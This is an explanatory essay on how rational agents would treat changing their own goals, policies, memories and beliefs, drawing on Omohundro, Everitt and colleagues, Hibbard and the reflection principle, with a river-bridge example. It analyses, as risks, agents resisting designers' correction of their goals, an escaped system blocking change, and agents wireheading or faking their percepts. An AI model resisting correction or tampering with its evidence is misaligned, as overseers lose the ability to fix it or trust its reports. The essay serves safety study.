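# How rational agents would treat the power to change their own memories and beliefs

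## What an agent can change about itself

In the theory of rational agents, self-modification is an action by which an agent changes its own workings. A program with write access to its own files can do this, and so could a robot that works out how to open its own casing. Most writing on the subject deals with changes to an agent's goals or to the rule it uses to choose actions. But an agent might also be able to change its memory, which is its record of what it has done and observed, or its beliefs, which are the model it uses to predict what will happen next. People can do something like this in a small way. For example, a job candidate who talks herself into confidence before an interview has changed a belief without learning anything.

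An agent that could rewrite its beliefs could make itself certain that all is well, and one that could edit its memory could delete any evidence to the contrary. Work on whether a rational agent would do such things starts from an argument about goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that capable goal-seeking systems will, with some exceptions, protect their goals from change. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into theorems about agents that can change their goals or their rule for choosing actions. Those theorems do not cover changes to beliefs or memories. Extending the argument to such changes takes further steps, though it can start from the same model of an agent.

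### Actions, percepts and the value of a policy

The model divides time into steps. At each step the agent takes an action $a$ and then receives a percept $e$ from the environment, which is everything the agent senses at that step. For a chess program, the action is a move and the percept is the opponent's reply. For a robot, they might be a turn of the wheels and a camera image. The history $h$ is the true sequence of all actions and percepts so far, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$ The latest percept may not show everything that matters, and an action at the start can still make a difference a thousand steps later.

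Three functions of the history describe the agent:

- The belief, or world model, $\rho$ takes a history and a next action and gives the probability of each possible percept.
- The policy $\pi$ takes a history and gives the next action.
- The utility function $u$ takes a history and scores, between 0 and 1, how well it meets the agent's goal.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical reward, is a special case where the percept includes the reward and $u$ returns the latest one. A utility function over whole histories can also depend on what the agent did to get its percepts, which matters if the agent can fake them.

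Agents of this kind usually prefer utility sooner to utility later. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 expresses this, since each step of delay multiplies a score by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a score ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value, and the whole future can be worth at most $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$. The value of following policy $\pi$ after history $h$ is then

$$V^{\pi}(h) = \sum_{e} \rho(e \mid ha)\,\bigl[\,u(hae) + \gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\,\bigr], \qquad a = \pi(h).$$

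To compute the value of a policy $\pi$, the agent considers the action that $\pi$ prescribes and each percept that might follow. For each percept, it adds the utility of the resulting history to the discounted value of continuing from there. It then weights these totals by the percepts' probabilities under $\rho$ and sums them. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value after any history. The probabilities in $\rho$ are the agent's own, so an agent with a bad world model can follow a policy that is optimal in this sense and still come to harm.

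In the running example, an agent has to reach a town across a river, and its world model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the old bridge being sound. Crossing is worth 1 if the bridge is sound and 0 if it is not. A detour by road is worth 0.7 either way. Crossing therefore has an expected value of $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$, which is less than 0.7, so the agent takes the detour. It would cross only if its probability that the bridge is sound rose above 0.7.

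### AIXI, the ideal agent outside its world

The best-known agent of this type is AIXI, a mathematical construction by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) calls it "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". AIXI considers every computable environment, meaning every world that a computer program could simulate. It gives simpler environments more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit in the program's length. As percepts come in, it uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the environments that predicted them, and it plans with the resulting mixture as its world model. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent earns a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity,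 though another agent may do better in any particular environment. AIXI is incomputable, so engineers can only approximate it.

AIXI also has a perfect record of its past, because its policy takes the complete history as input and nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite that policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is running him. Genewein and colleagues point out that none of AIXI's hypotheses includes AIXI itself, because the hypotheses are all computable and AIXI is not. This becomes a bigger problem when two such agents share a world, because each is part of the other's environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives this as a case in which the true environment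 lies outside the class that AIXI considers.

Several proposals put the agent back into its world. One gives the agent and its hypothetical environments access to the same imaginary device, a "reflective oracle", so that the agent's hypotheses can include agents of its own kind. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but the agent still has unlimited computing power, and they consider it unclear how the theory treats an agent that improves itself. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went much further. In their most extreme model, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, so any part of it can be changed. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can be very useful.

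Most work on self-modification keeps the cycle of action and percept, but adds actions that let the agent change itself.

### The parts within reach

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, every action combines an ordinary action in the world, such as a chess move, with the name of the policy that the agent will use at the next step. An agent that leaves itself unchanged names its present policy again. In a variant, the agent names its next utility function instead. Both versions deliberately exaggerate by letting the agent make any such change at any time, knowing exactly what it is doing. Real changes are often clumsier, and their paper mentions a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, allow for accidents with a "corruption function", which takes the present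 policy, the state of the world and the latest action, and returns the agent's next policy.

An agent inside its world could alter five things.

- **Its policy.** The agent at the river could install the rule "cross every bridge" and leave its beliefs and its goal as they were.
- **Its utility function.** Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. One command resets its utility function to return 1 for every position, and from then on any move is as good as any other.
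- **Its world model.** The agent could overwrite the 0.6 in $\rho$ with 0.99.
- **Its stored record.** If the agent has read a notice condemning the bridge, it could delete the entry.
- **Its incoming percepts.** It could tape a photograph of a sound bridge over its camera.

Everitt and colleagues model changes to the policy and the utility function because, in their view, these cover how a modification affects what the agent will do and how it will evaluate things. This is partly right even for changes to the world model or memory. An agent that has altered either one will act differently after the same true history, and in that sense its policy has changed. But it still matters which part the agent altered, because an agent with an altered memory may have an intact policy that receives the wrong input. It computes $\pi(m)$, where $m$ is its memory, when it should compute $\pi(h)$, where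 $h$ is the true history. In AIXI, $m$ and $h$ are always the same, so this problem does not arise.

### Learning, editing beliefs and tampering with evidence

In this model, an agent does not modify its beliefs when it learns. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about policies. They note that standard learning algorithms such as Q-learning keep revising the preferred action in each state, but follow one fixed rule from histories to actions. The rule gives new answers as the history grows. Beliefs can be read the same way, because $\rho$ is also a rule that takes the whole history as input.

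Suppose that, according to $\rho$, a heavy lorry always crosses a sound bridge safely and crosses an unsound one safely a quarter of the time. The agent waits by the road and sees a lorry cross safely. By Bayes' rule, its probability that the bridge is sound rises to $0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.25)$, or about 0.86, so it now crosses. The agent has not rewritten $\rho$, which already implied 0.86 for that history. It can also tell in advance that this kind of learning is worthwhile. If waiting has no downside, the agent expects with probability 0.7 to see the lorry cross safely and then cross at a value of 0.86, and with probability 0.3 to see the lorry fall through and then take the detour at a value of 0.7. The average is 0.81, which is better than the 0.7 from taking the detour at once.

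Belief modification is a change to the world model that is not an update on evidence. For example, the agent could open the file that holds $\rho$ and change the 0.6 to 0.86, though no lorry has passed. It would then assign the same probability to the bridge being sound as the agent that waited. But the waiting agent reaches 0.86 only if the lorry survives, which is more likely if the bridge is sound, whereas the edit gives 0.86 whether or not the bridge is sound. Memory modification is any change to the record, such as deleting the notice, other than adding the latest action and percept.

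Evidence tampering changes what an agent observes without altering its memory or world model. Everitt and Hutter describe a hypothetical surveillance agent that is rewarded for low crime and short-circuits its cameras so that it sees no crime. Its memory of the black images is accurate. In the extreme case, an agent builds a "delusion box" around itself and controls everything it observes. Such behaviour is usually called wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a lever for pleasure and neglected food. Some writers also use the word for changes of goal.

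The separation matters in practice because an agent that doesn't want to change its goals may still want to fake its percepts. If its goal is a high reward reading, it can achieve that goal very well by seizing the sensor. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) therefore try to prevent this by changing what the agent tries to maximise and constraining its actions.

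### From goals to beliefs

Omohundro argues that an agent considering a change to its utility function can predict that its later self will pursue the new goal. Judged by its present goal, that is nearly always a loss, so the agent declines. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a malicious arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would work against its old goal rather than merely stop serving it. To refuse the change, the agent needs no special attachment to its goals, only a desire for books to survive and the ability to foresee what it would do to them afterward.

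Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent might have an unusual utility function that is satisfied only when the utility function stored inside it has the value zero. If storage takes a lot of resources, an agent might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. And an agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would harm it, and let its opponent know in order to deter an attack. Omohundro credits this last case to Carl Shulman. He observed that all three exceptions arise because a utility function is physically stored in the world. Beliefs and memories are too, so there is reason to look for similar exceptions among them.

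It is less obvious whether the main argument applies here. The agent at the river wants to arrive, and its goal does not include holding any particular opinion of the bridge. The question is whether it would choose to make itself believe that the bridge is sound, or to forget having read that it is unsound. Neither edit would change whether the bridge holds. Writing 0.99 into its world model might still seem attractive, because the agent would then compute a value of 0.99 for crossing, well above the 0.7 it can get from the detour. The answer depends on whether the agent should count that 0.99 when deciding whether to make the edit.

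## Why foresight and present goals make self-modification safe

The same question arises for goals. If the chess agent reset its utility function to a constant 1, it would score every position as perfect. Whether this is a reason to make the change depends on whether the agent judges the result by its current utility function or its future one, and on whether it foresees that the change will make it play differently. Everitt and colleagues combined these choices into three definitions of value and proved how an agent would behave under each.

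### Actions that name a successor

An action in the model is a pair $a = (\check{a}, \pi')$ of a world action and the policy for the next step. The initial policy $\pi_1$ therefore chooses only the first action, which includes the next policy, $\pi_2$. Then $\pi_2$ chooses the second action, which includes $\pi_3$, and so on. A policy that always chooses itself as the next policy is "non-modifying", and an agent that follows one behaves like an ordinary agent that cannot change itself.

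The agent chooses its next policy before it receives the percept for the current step. A chess agent, for example, has to choose before it sees its opponent's reply, so it needs a policy that will do well after every reply it might get.

Not every policy can have a name, because that would require at least as many actions as policies. A policy assigns an action to every history, and there are always more ways to do that than there are actions. Everitt and colleagues suggest using computer programs as the names. They also prove that one can always add a name for an optimal policy, so leaving other policies unnamed need not make the agent perform worse.

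When the agent changes its utility function instead, the action is a pair $(\check{a}, u')$. This alters its behaviour indirectly, because its later self will choose whatever is optimal for $u'$. An agent that can choose any utility function can bring about any later behaviour, because in an ordinary model without self-modification, every policy is optimal for some utility function. For example, a policy is optimal for the function that gives 1 when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

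The theorems about safe modification assume modification-independence, which means that the probabilities in $\rho$ and the scores in $u$ depend on world actions and percepts, not on which policies or utility functions the agent has installed. The chess opponent, for example, responds to moves on the board, and a win is worth the same whatever the agent has done to its own code. If $h$ is a history that includes the agent's changes to itself, $\check{h}$ is the same history with those changes removed, and $u$ depends only on $\check{h}$.

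A designer could instead write a utility function that punishes all self-modification, but Everitt and colleagues prefer not to because some changes are useful. For example, an agent might rewrite its code to run faster while behaving in essentially the same way. It would be hard to write a utility function that allowed only such changes.

### Three ways to value a change

Suppose an agent with utility function $u$ has reached history $h$ and is considering an action $a$ that would give it a new policy $\pi'$ or a new utility function $u'$. The value of an action is usually written $Q$. Everitt and colleagues compare three versions:

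$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Hedonistic:}\quad & Q^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(ha) = \mathbb{E}_e\bigl[\,u'(\check{h}\check{a}e) + \gamma V^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(hae)\,\bigr]\\
\text{Ignorant:}\quad & Q^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}(ha) = \mathbb{E}_e\bigl[\,u(\check{h}\check{a}e) + \gamma V^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}(hae)\,\bigr]\\
\text{Realistic:}\quad & Q^{\mathrm{re}}(ha) = \mathbb{E}_e\bigl[\,u(\check{h}\check{a}e) + \gamma V^{\mathrm{re},\pi'}(hae)\,\bigr]
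\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_e$ is the average over possible percepts, weighted by their probabilities under $\rho$. $V^{\pi}(h)$ is the value of the action $\pi$ would choose after $h$. The superscript $\pi$ is the policy the agent is evaluating, which includes any changes it plans to make to itself.

The hedonistic agent scores the result of each action by $u'$, the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent scores results by its present $u$ and assumes it will keep following $\pi$ however it modifies itself. The realistic agent also uses its present $u$, but it expects to follow $\pi'$ after the action. If the agent changes its utility function, $\pi'$ is the policy that is optimal for $u'$.

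Some invented figures for the chess agent show how much this matters. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and that the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 a step if it keeps trying to win, which gives a discounted total of $0.5/(1 - 0.9) = 5$. If it sets its utility to a constant 1, its later self will not care which moves it makes, and we can assume that this careless play earns 0.1 a step. The agent can still make a good move at the moment of the change, so the change is worth $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.1/(1-0.9) = 1.4$ in chess reward, compared with 5 for continuing to try to win.

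| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy expected to act | Value if it leaves its utility alone | Value if it sets its utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Later | Present | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Present | Later | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. Theorem 14 generalises this result. If $u'$ gives 1 to every history, then a policy that always installs $u'$ has the highest possible hedonistic value after any history, whatever world actions it takes. Each step scores 1, so the total is the maximum, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The chess agent could submit illegal moves forever and still achieve this value.

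As defined here, the hedonistic agent also fails to foresee how its play will change, but foresight would not help it. Everitt and colleagues note that the equivalent of Theorem 14 still holds if the agent correctly predicts its later actions, because those actions will score 1 whatever they are. In the worst case, the changed agent cares only about surviving to keep enjoying its perfect scores, and it may be hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to being switched off. Everitt and colleagues leave open which conditions would produce which result.

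The ignorant agent is indifferent to this change and, by Theorem 15, to any other change it could make. If two policies behave identically except that they install different successors after a history $h$, their ignorant values after $h$ are equal. To the ignorant agent, the choice of successor affects neither the percepts nor the utility, and it assumes that its later actions will follow the present plan in either case. (Everitt and colleagues assume here that the policies ignore past modifications, to simplify the theorem's statement.) An optimal ignorant agent may therefore install a disastrous policy, or damage its own circuits, without expecting any loss.

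Agents designed as if their actions could never affect their own workings are typically ignorant in this sense. But an agent with an excellent model of how it might change itself could also use the ignorant value function, in which case it would choose its actions without using that knowledge. Everitt and colleagues argue that designers who neglect the possibility of self-modification are likely to build either an ignorant agent or a hedonistic one.

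### Why the successors of a realistic agent act well

The realistic chess agent compares 5 with 1.4 and leaves its utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues judge an agent's performance by the utility it can expect under its initial utility function $u_1$, given how its changes will affect its later actions. The realistic value function computes exactly this quantity, so they call it "nearly tautological" that an agent maximising it performs well.

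It is less obvious that the agent's successors will act well too, since the initial policy chooses only one action and later policies choose the rest. Theorem 16 deals with this. Suppose that $\rho$ and $u_1$ are modification-independent and that $\pi_1$ is optimal for the realistic value function. Then at every step $t$, after any sequence of percepts,

$$Q_1^{\mathrm{re}}\bigl(h\,\pi_t(h)\bigr) = Q_1^{\mathrm{re}}\bigl(h\,\pi_1(h)\bigr),$$

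where $h$ is the history that the agent has actually produced and the subscript 1 means that $u_1$ does the scoring. The action that the current policy chooses is as good, by the original goal, as the action that the original policy would have chosen.

The proof is by induction. The first action is optimal by assumption, because $\pi_1$ chooses it, so the proof only needs to show that an optimal action at one step leads to an optimal action at the next.

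Now suppose that $\pi_t$ chooses optimally after history $h$, and that its choice consists of the world action $\check{a}$ and the successor $\pi_{t+1}$. Suppose also that $\pi_{t+1}$ would act suboptimally after some percept $e'$. The agent could have taken the same world action and named $\pi_1$ as its successor. The current step would have gone just as well, since the world action, the probabilities of the percepts and the utility would all have been the same. From the next step on, $\pi_1$ would have done at least as well as $\pi_{t+1}$ after every percept, and strictly better after $e'$. Averaged over the percepts, this gives

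$$Q_1^{\mathrm{re}}\bigl(h(\check{a}, \pi_{t+1})\bigr) < Q_1^{\mathrm{re}}\bigl(h(\check{a}, \pi_1)\bigr).$$

But then $\pi_t$ did not choose optimally, which contradicts the assumption. So $\pi_{t+1}$ must act optimally after every percept that might arrive. The same reasoning applies to $\pi_{t+2}$ and every later policy.

This comparison relies on Everitt and colleagues' separate proof that an optimal policy's value does not depend on the past self-modifications in a history. Naming $\pi_{t+1}$ and naming $\pi_1$ lead to different histories, because a history includes the agent's changes to itself, so the two can be compared only if those changes don't affect the optimal value. They don't, because there is always an optimal policy that never modifies itself and ignores past modifications. Its value is the same whatever changes the history contains, and every other optimal policy has the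 same value.

The river example shows why the inequality is strict. Suppose the agent is waiting to see whether the lorry gets across and has to choose its next policy before it finds out. The best policy is to cross only if the lorry crosses safely, which is worth 0.81 before discounting. The rule "cross every bridge" does just as well if the lorry gets across, but if the lorry falls, the rule scores 0 when the detour would have scored 0.7. The agent gives the lorry a 0.3 probability of falling, so the rule is worth 0.60, which is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ less than the best policy.

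An agent that gave zero probability to the lorry falling would expect no loss from the rule. The model rules out such cases by requiring $\rho$ to give every percept a probability above zero. A successor that acts badly after even a very unlikely percept then has a slightly lower value, so an optimal agent rejects it.

Under Theorem 16, the agent may still rewrite its code for speed or switch between two equally good policies. It may do so at any time and for no reason, because the theorem doesn't restrict how the agent breaks ties. Everitt and colleagues therefore call all optimal policies "essentially non-modifying".

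### Hibbard's earlier result and the Gödel machine

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a related result. His policies also choose both an action and a successor, and his value function is equivalent to the realistic one. His Proposition 4 shows that if an optimal policy $\pi^*$ replaces itself only when the replacement has a strictly higher value, it keeps itself after every history.

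The proof is by contradiction. If switching to another policy were strictly better, that policy would do strictly better after at least one percept. But after that percept, $\pi^*$ would choose the best available combination of action and successor, so no other policy could do better. Besides the rule about ties, the proposition assumes that the discount factor is constant and that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program. Hibbard concludes that the agent will not change its utility function or its discounting.

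His rule about ties is practical, since there seems little point in making a change that brings no benefit. It also follows the Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. The machine spends part of its computing time searching for proofs about possible rewrites, and makes a rewrite only when it has proved that doing so will increase its expected utility. The same test applies to the code that contains its goals. In a passage Hibbard quotes, Schmidhuber states that a rewrite of the utility function must be "useful according to the present utility function".

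The Gödel machine can gain from rewriting itself because it may start with poor code, whereas the agent in Theorem 16 starts with an optimal policy, which no change can improve. Both agents judge a change by how their later behaviour would serve the goal they have now.

Everitt and colleagues point out that the rule about ties limits Proposition 4, which establishes only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. Other optimal policies might. Hibbard's statement is also true of ignorant agents. An ignorant agent sees every change as a tie, so it never modifies itself if it requires a strict gain, but it may wreck itself if it breaks ties at random. A realistic agent can also break ties at random, but the successors it chooses between really are equally good. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, which is more useful to a designer who cannot control how the agent chooses between options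 that it values equally.

### The limits of the guarantee

The equation in Theorem 16 holds only for histories that the agent reaches through its own choices. If the chess agent always opens with its king's pawn, it loses nothing by installing a successor that would play absurdly after a queen's pawn opening. The opponent's moves cannot trigger the absurd play, since the successor has to act well after every possible percept. But the agent could trigger it by opening with the wrong pawn by mistake, so the guarantee is less secure for agents that choose imperfectly.

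The agent also judges its changes by its own world model. Suppose that two roads around the river look equally good under $\rho$, but a flood has washed one of them away. The agent could install a rule that always takes the washed-out road and expect no harm from it. "Safe" in this theorem means that the agent expects no loss of initial utility, though a better-informed observer might expect a large loss.

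The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change will do. Everitt and colleagues regard this as the main assumption to relax, because a real agent would have to learn which of its actions alter its own workings. They argue that the theorem covers agents with fewer ways to change themselves, since those agents have fewer chances to do harm. But the proof requires that the agent can always keep a good policy. A Mars rover might be unable to do so if every route leads over rocks that could break its computer.

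Even with perfect knowledge, the agent protects whatever goal it starts with. If $u_1$ misstates what the designers wanted, they may try to correct it, and Everitt and colleagues expect the agent to resist. Their theorem covers only changes the agent itself makes, but the same calculation applies when someone else proposes the change. Suppose the designers of the chess agent realise that they wanted instructive games and did not much care who won. If the corrected agent would earn 0.2 a step by the old score, the agent values the correction at $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.2/(1-0.9) = 2.3$ and carrying on as before at 5. It would block the correction if it could do so by giving up less than 2.7 in value.

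*On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) describes a more extreme case, in which a highly intelligent system has already escaped its containment by the time its designers notice the mistake. They could not then change its goal, because a change would not maximise the goal it had. Whether a real system could prevent correction depends on its abilities, but the incentive to do so comes from the same reasoning that stops the agent from replacing its own goal with a trivial one. A designer who wants an agent to preserve a good goal and accept correction of a bad one has to add something to the realistic value function.

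The same problem affects agents that are supposed to learn what people value. If a designer implements this learning as a series of changes to $u_1$, a realistic agent will want to stop the changes and become an agent that no longer learns, because its present utility function assigns no value to satisfying the next one. The designer can avoid this by using a single fixed function of the whole history, whose scores depend on what the agent has observed about people's wishes. The agent then has no change of utility function to prevent.

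A third difficulty is that an agent that maximises expected utility may never try the actions that would reveal a mistake in its world model. The agent at the river would take the detour every time and might never find out that the bridge is sound. Designers sometimes make an agent explore by having it act at random in a small share of its steps. Because random actions usually lower expected utility, a realistic agent may remove the code that produces them. So the reasoning that makes an agent right, by its own standards, to keep its goal can also lead it to keep false beliefs about the world.

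Theorem 16 also does not rule out evidence tampering. The chess agent will keep its original utility function, but that function returns the reward in the latest percept, so the agent might alter the chess program to report a win after every move.

### The step from policies to memory and belief

A lemma in the appendix to the paper by Everitt and colleagues suggests how the result might extend to other changes. For any policy that modifies itself, they define an "associated world policy", which maps each possible history of the world to the world action the agent would take after following through all its self-modifications. This policy includes no self-modification itself, but they prove that it gives every history of the world the same probability as the original policy does, and that it has the same value. An unmodified agent with the right policy can therefore gain anything that an agent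 could gain through self-modification.

Their theorems cover only changes to the policy and the utility function. In both versions of the model, $\rho$ stays fixed and every policy receives the true history. Extending the result to memory and belief requires a further argument, which starts from the fact that the lemma concerns the agent's actions, and changes to memory or belief also affect those actions.

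Suppose the agent replaces its world model $\rho$ with another model $\rho'$. From then on it plans with $\rho'$, so after each true history it takes whatever action is best according to $\rho'$. Or suppose it alters its memory, so that after the true history $h$ its record is $m(h)$ and it takes the action $\pi(m(h))$. In both cases, the true history determines the agent's action. This gives a map $g$ from true histories to actions, which is an ordinary policy, even if no part of the agent contains it in that form.

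If the change affects the world only through the agent's later actions, then the value of making it, judged by the agent's present $\rho$ and $u$, is the value of following $g$. No policy can have a higher value than the optimal one, so

$$V^{g}(h) \le V^{*}(h),$$

where $V^{*}(h)$ is the highest value that any policy can achieve after $h$. An agent that already acts optimally gets $V^{*}(h)$ by leaving itself alone. It therefore has nothing to gain from editing its memory or its world model. If the edit would lead it to act suboptimally after some percept that it might receive, it expects a loss, for the same reason as in Theorem 16. It might still make an edit that would leave its actions equally good, such as deleting a record that could never affect any decision.

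The same argument applies to a scrambled memory. If the agent doesn't know how an edit will turn out, it faces a lottery over several maps $g$, and their average value cannot exceed the value of the best policy.

In this calculation, the edited model $\rho'$ only determines what the agent will do, and the present model $\rho$ supplies the probabilities. At the river, the agent uses the 0.99 it would write into its world model to predict that it will cross, not as evidence that the bridge will hold. An agent that treated the 0.99 as evidence would make the same kind of mistake as the hedonistic agent, because it would judge the change by the standards the change would give it.

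Hibbard considered whether his own proposition would also stop an agent from ever improving its world model. He answered that an agent cannot use its existing model to check in advance whether a different model would predict better, so it must compare how well each model fits the history of its actions and observations. In his framework, the agent already does this when it learns, so it needs no separate decision to modify itself.

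Later work by some of the same people still deals mainly with policies and goals. The corruption function in Everitt and Hutter's 2018 paper returns the agent's next policy, so their model would presumably have to represent damage to a memory as a change in policy. Catt's thesis includes an adapted version of the first chapter of the textbook that Hutter and colleagues published in 2024. That chapter's discussion of safety covers an agent's goal and why the agent would keep it, but not memory or belief.

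The argument for memory and belief relies on all the assumptions of Theorem 16, and some are harder to accept here. The agent must know the true history when it decides on the edit, but it may not if its record is already damaged. Its utility function must not refer to its own beliefs, or an edit could satisfy the goal directly. Modification-independence is also more doubtful, because other people often respond to what someone believes. If a guard at the bridge lets only confident travellers cross, then writing 0.99 into the world model changes what the guard does before the agent acts again, and $g$ alone no longer determines what the edit is worth.

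## Changing one's model of the world

The model of self-modification extends to beliefs if each action is a pair $(\check{a}, \rho')$, where $\check{a}$ is an action in the world and $\rho'$ is the world model the agent will use from the next step on. The agent keeps its goal and still chooses whatever is best according to its current world model, $\rho$. It chooses $\rho' = \rho$ when it leaves its world model alone, including when it is only learning from percepts.

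### Which model judges the change

A world model matters twice when an agent thinks about its future. It determines which actions the later agent will choose, and it supplies the probabilities of what those actions will lead to. Let $V_{\sigma}^{\pi}$ be the value of following policy $\pi$ when a model $\sigma$ supplies the probabilities, and let $\pi_{\sigma}$ be the policy that is best according to $\sigma$. If nothing else happens between the change and the next choice, an agent could value installing $\rho'$ in any of these ways:

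$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{By the new model:}\quad & V_{\rho'}^{\pi_{\rho'}}\\
\text{By the present model, without foresight:}\quad & V_{\rho}^{\pi_{\rho}}\\
\text{By the present model, with foresight:}\quad & V_{\rho}^{\pi_{\rho'}}
\end{aligned}
$$

They correspond to the hedonistic, ignorant and realistic value functions. The correspondence is an extension by analogy and not a published result.

Suppose the agent at the river can raise its belief that the bridge is sound from 0.6 to 0.99 before it chooses a route. The detour is still worth 0.7.

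| Counterpart of | Model that supplies the probabilities | Model expected to choose the route | Value if the belief stays at 0.6 | Value if the belief rises to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic agent | New | New | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Ignorant agent | Present | Present | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Realistic agent | Present | New | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The realistic agent predicts that it would cross after the edit. It still thinks that the bridge has a 0.6 chance of holding, so it values the edit at 0.6 and refuses. The ignorant agent expects to take the detour whatever it writes into its world model, so it is indifferent to the edit and might make it by accident. The hedonistic agent's counterpart makes the edit and would not stop at 0.99, because 0.999 looks better still. Since every percept must keep a probability above zero, the belief can approach 1 but never reach it, so for any edit there is a more attractive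 one.

The overconfident traveller keeps its goal, unlike the chess agent that resets its utility function. It still tries to reach the town, but by the original estimate it has a 0.4 chance of going into the river.

Whether a smaller edit does harm depends on what the agent could still observe. If it has to choose a route at once, lowering the 0.6 to 0.3 changes nothing, since it takes the detour either way. But if it can wait for the heavy lorry before choosing, the edit does harm. A safe crossing by the lorry would raise the 0.3 only to 0.63, so the agent would take the detour when its unedited self would have crossed. It would get 0.7 on average instead of 0.81.

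Raising the agent's belief that the bridge is sound to 0.99 does harm in another way, by removing most of its reason to wait and watch the lorry. The agent would still conclude that the bridge is unsound if it waited and saw the lorry fall. But watching adds only about 0.005 to the value of the trip for an agent at 0.99, compared with 0.11 for an agent at 0.6, so almost any penalty for delay would make the more confident agent cross immediately.

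### Telling learning from editing

There is a simple way to check whether an expected change of belief could be learning. Under Bayesian updating, today's probability equals the expected value of tomorrow's. Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, derives this in one line from the law of total probability:

$$P(A) = \sum_i P(A \mid E_i)\,P(E_i),$$

where the $E_i$ are the possible results of an observation and exactly one of them will occur. In the lorry example, the agent expects with probability 0.7 to end up at about 0.86 and with probability 0.3 to end up at 0, and the average is 0.6. If it plans to overwrite the 0.6 with 0.99, the average is 0.99. An agent that can predict which way its opinion will move, on average, is expecting something other than evidence.

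The average alone can be fooled. Suppose the agent rolls a ten-sided die and makes itself nearly certain that the bridge is sound on six of the faces, and nearly certain that it is unsound on the other four. Its expected belief is still about 0.6, though a die has nothing to do with bridges. Huttegger distinguishes the averaging rule from a stricter one, which looks at each possible future belief separately:

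$$P\bigl(A \mid P_f(A) = r\bigr) = r.$$

Here $P_f(A)$ is the probability that the agent will later give to $A$. The lorry passes this test, because the bridge has a 0.86 chance of being sound in the cases where the agent comes to give that a probability of 0.86. The die fails it, because the chance is still 0.6 in the cases where the agent becomes nearly certain that the bridge is sound.

### The reflection principle

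The stricter equation is the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 as a requirement of rationality. According to the principle, people should treat their future selves as experts, so someone who learns only that she will give $A$ a probability of $r$ tomorrow should give it that probability now.

Van Fraassen supported the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent considers fair one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. Briggs (2009) sets out the bets in general form in *Distorted Reflection*, and they are easy to apply to the river. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that someone will raise its belief to 0.99 overnight.

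1. A bookmaker pays the agent 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the bridge is sound. They agree to cancel the sale if the belief does not rise.
2. The bookmaker also bets 19.5 cents at even odds that the belief will not rise.
3. If the belief does rise, the agent buys the ticket back for 99 cents, which now seems fair to it.

If the belief rises, the bookmaker makes 39 cents on the ticket and loses 19.5 cents on the side bet. If it doesn't rise, the bookmaker wins 19.5 cents on the side bet. Either way the agent loses 19.5 cents, whatever the state of the bridge.

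*Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (Christensen, 1991) criticised both the reflection principle and this kind of argument for it. Christensen's best-known example is an imaginary drug called LSQ, which makes people 0.99 certain that they can fly by flapping their arms. The principle implies that if you are sure you are about to take LSQ, you should already be 0.99 certain that you can fly, even though taking the drug is no evidence that you can.

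Raising one's own belief in the bridge to 0.99 is much like taking LSQ. An agent that followed the reflection principle without exception would therefore be easy to corrupt. Once it was sure the edit was coming, it would have to raise its belief to 0.99 in advance, so the edit would seem harmless. It would judge the change by the belief the change was going to give it, as the hedonistic agent's counterpart does.

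Christensen concluded that beliefs held at different times don't have to agree, any more than two people's beliefs do. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because nobody can plan or draw inferences over time without some coherence between earlier and later selves. The more common reply is to restrict the reflection principle to people who expect to update rationally. Briggs makes this precise by requiring the agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and that whatever it takes as evidence will be true. Given these two conditions and a few idealisations, such as perfect knowledge of one's own present beliefs, the principle follows from the axioms of probability. Someone expecting to take LSQ fails one condition or the other, since the drug must either push belief beyond the evidence or plant false evidence.

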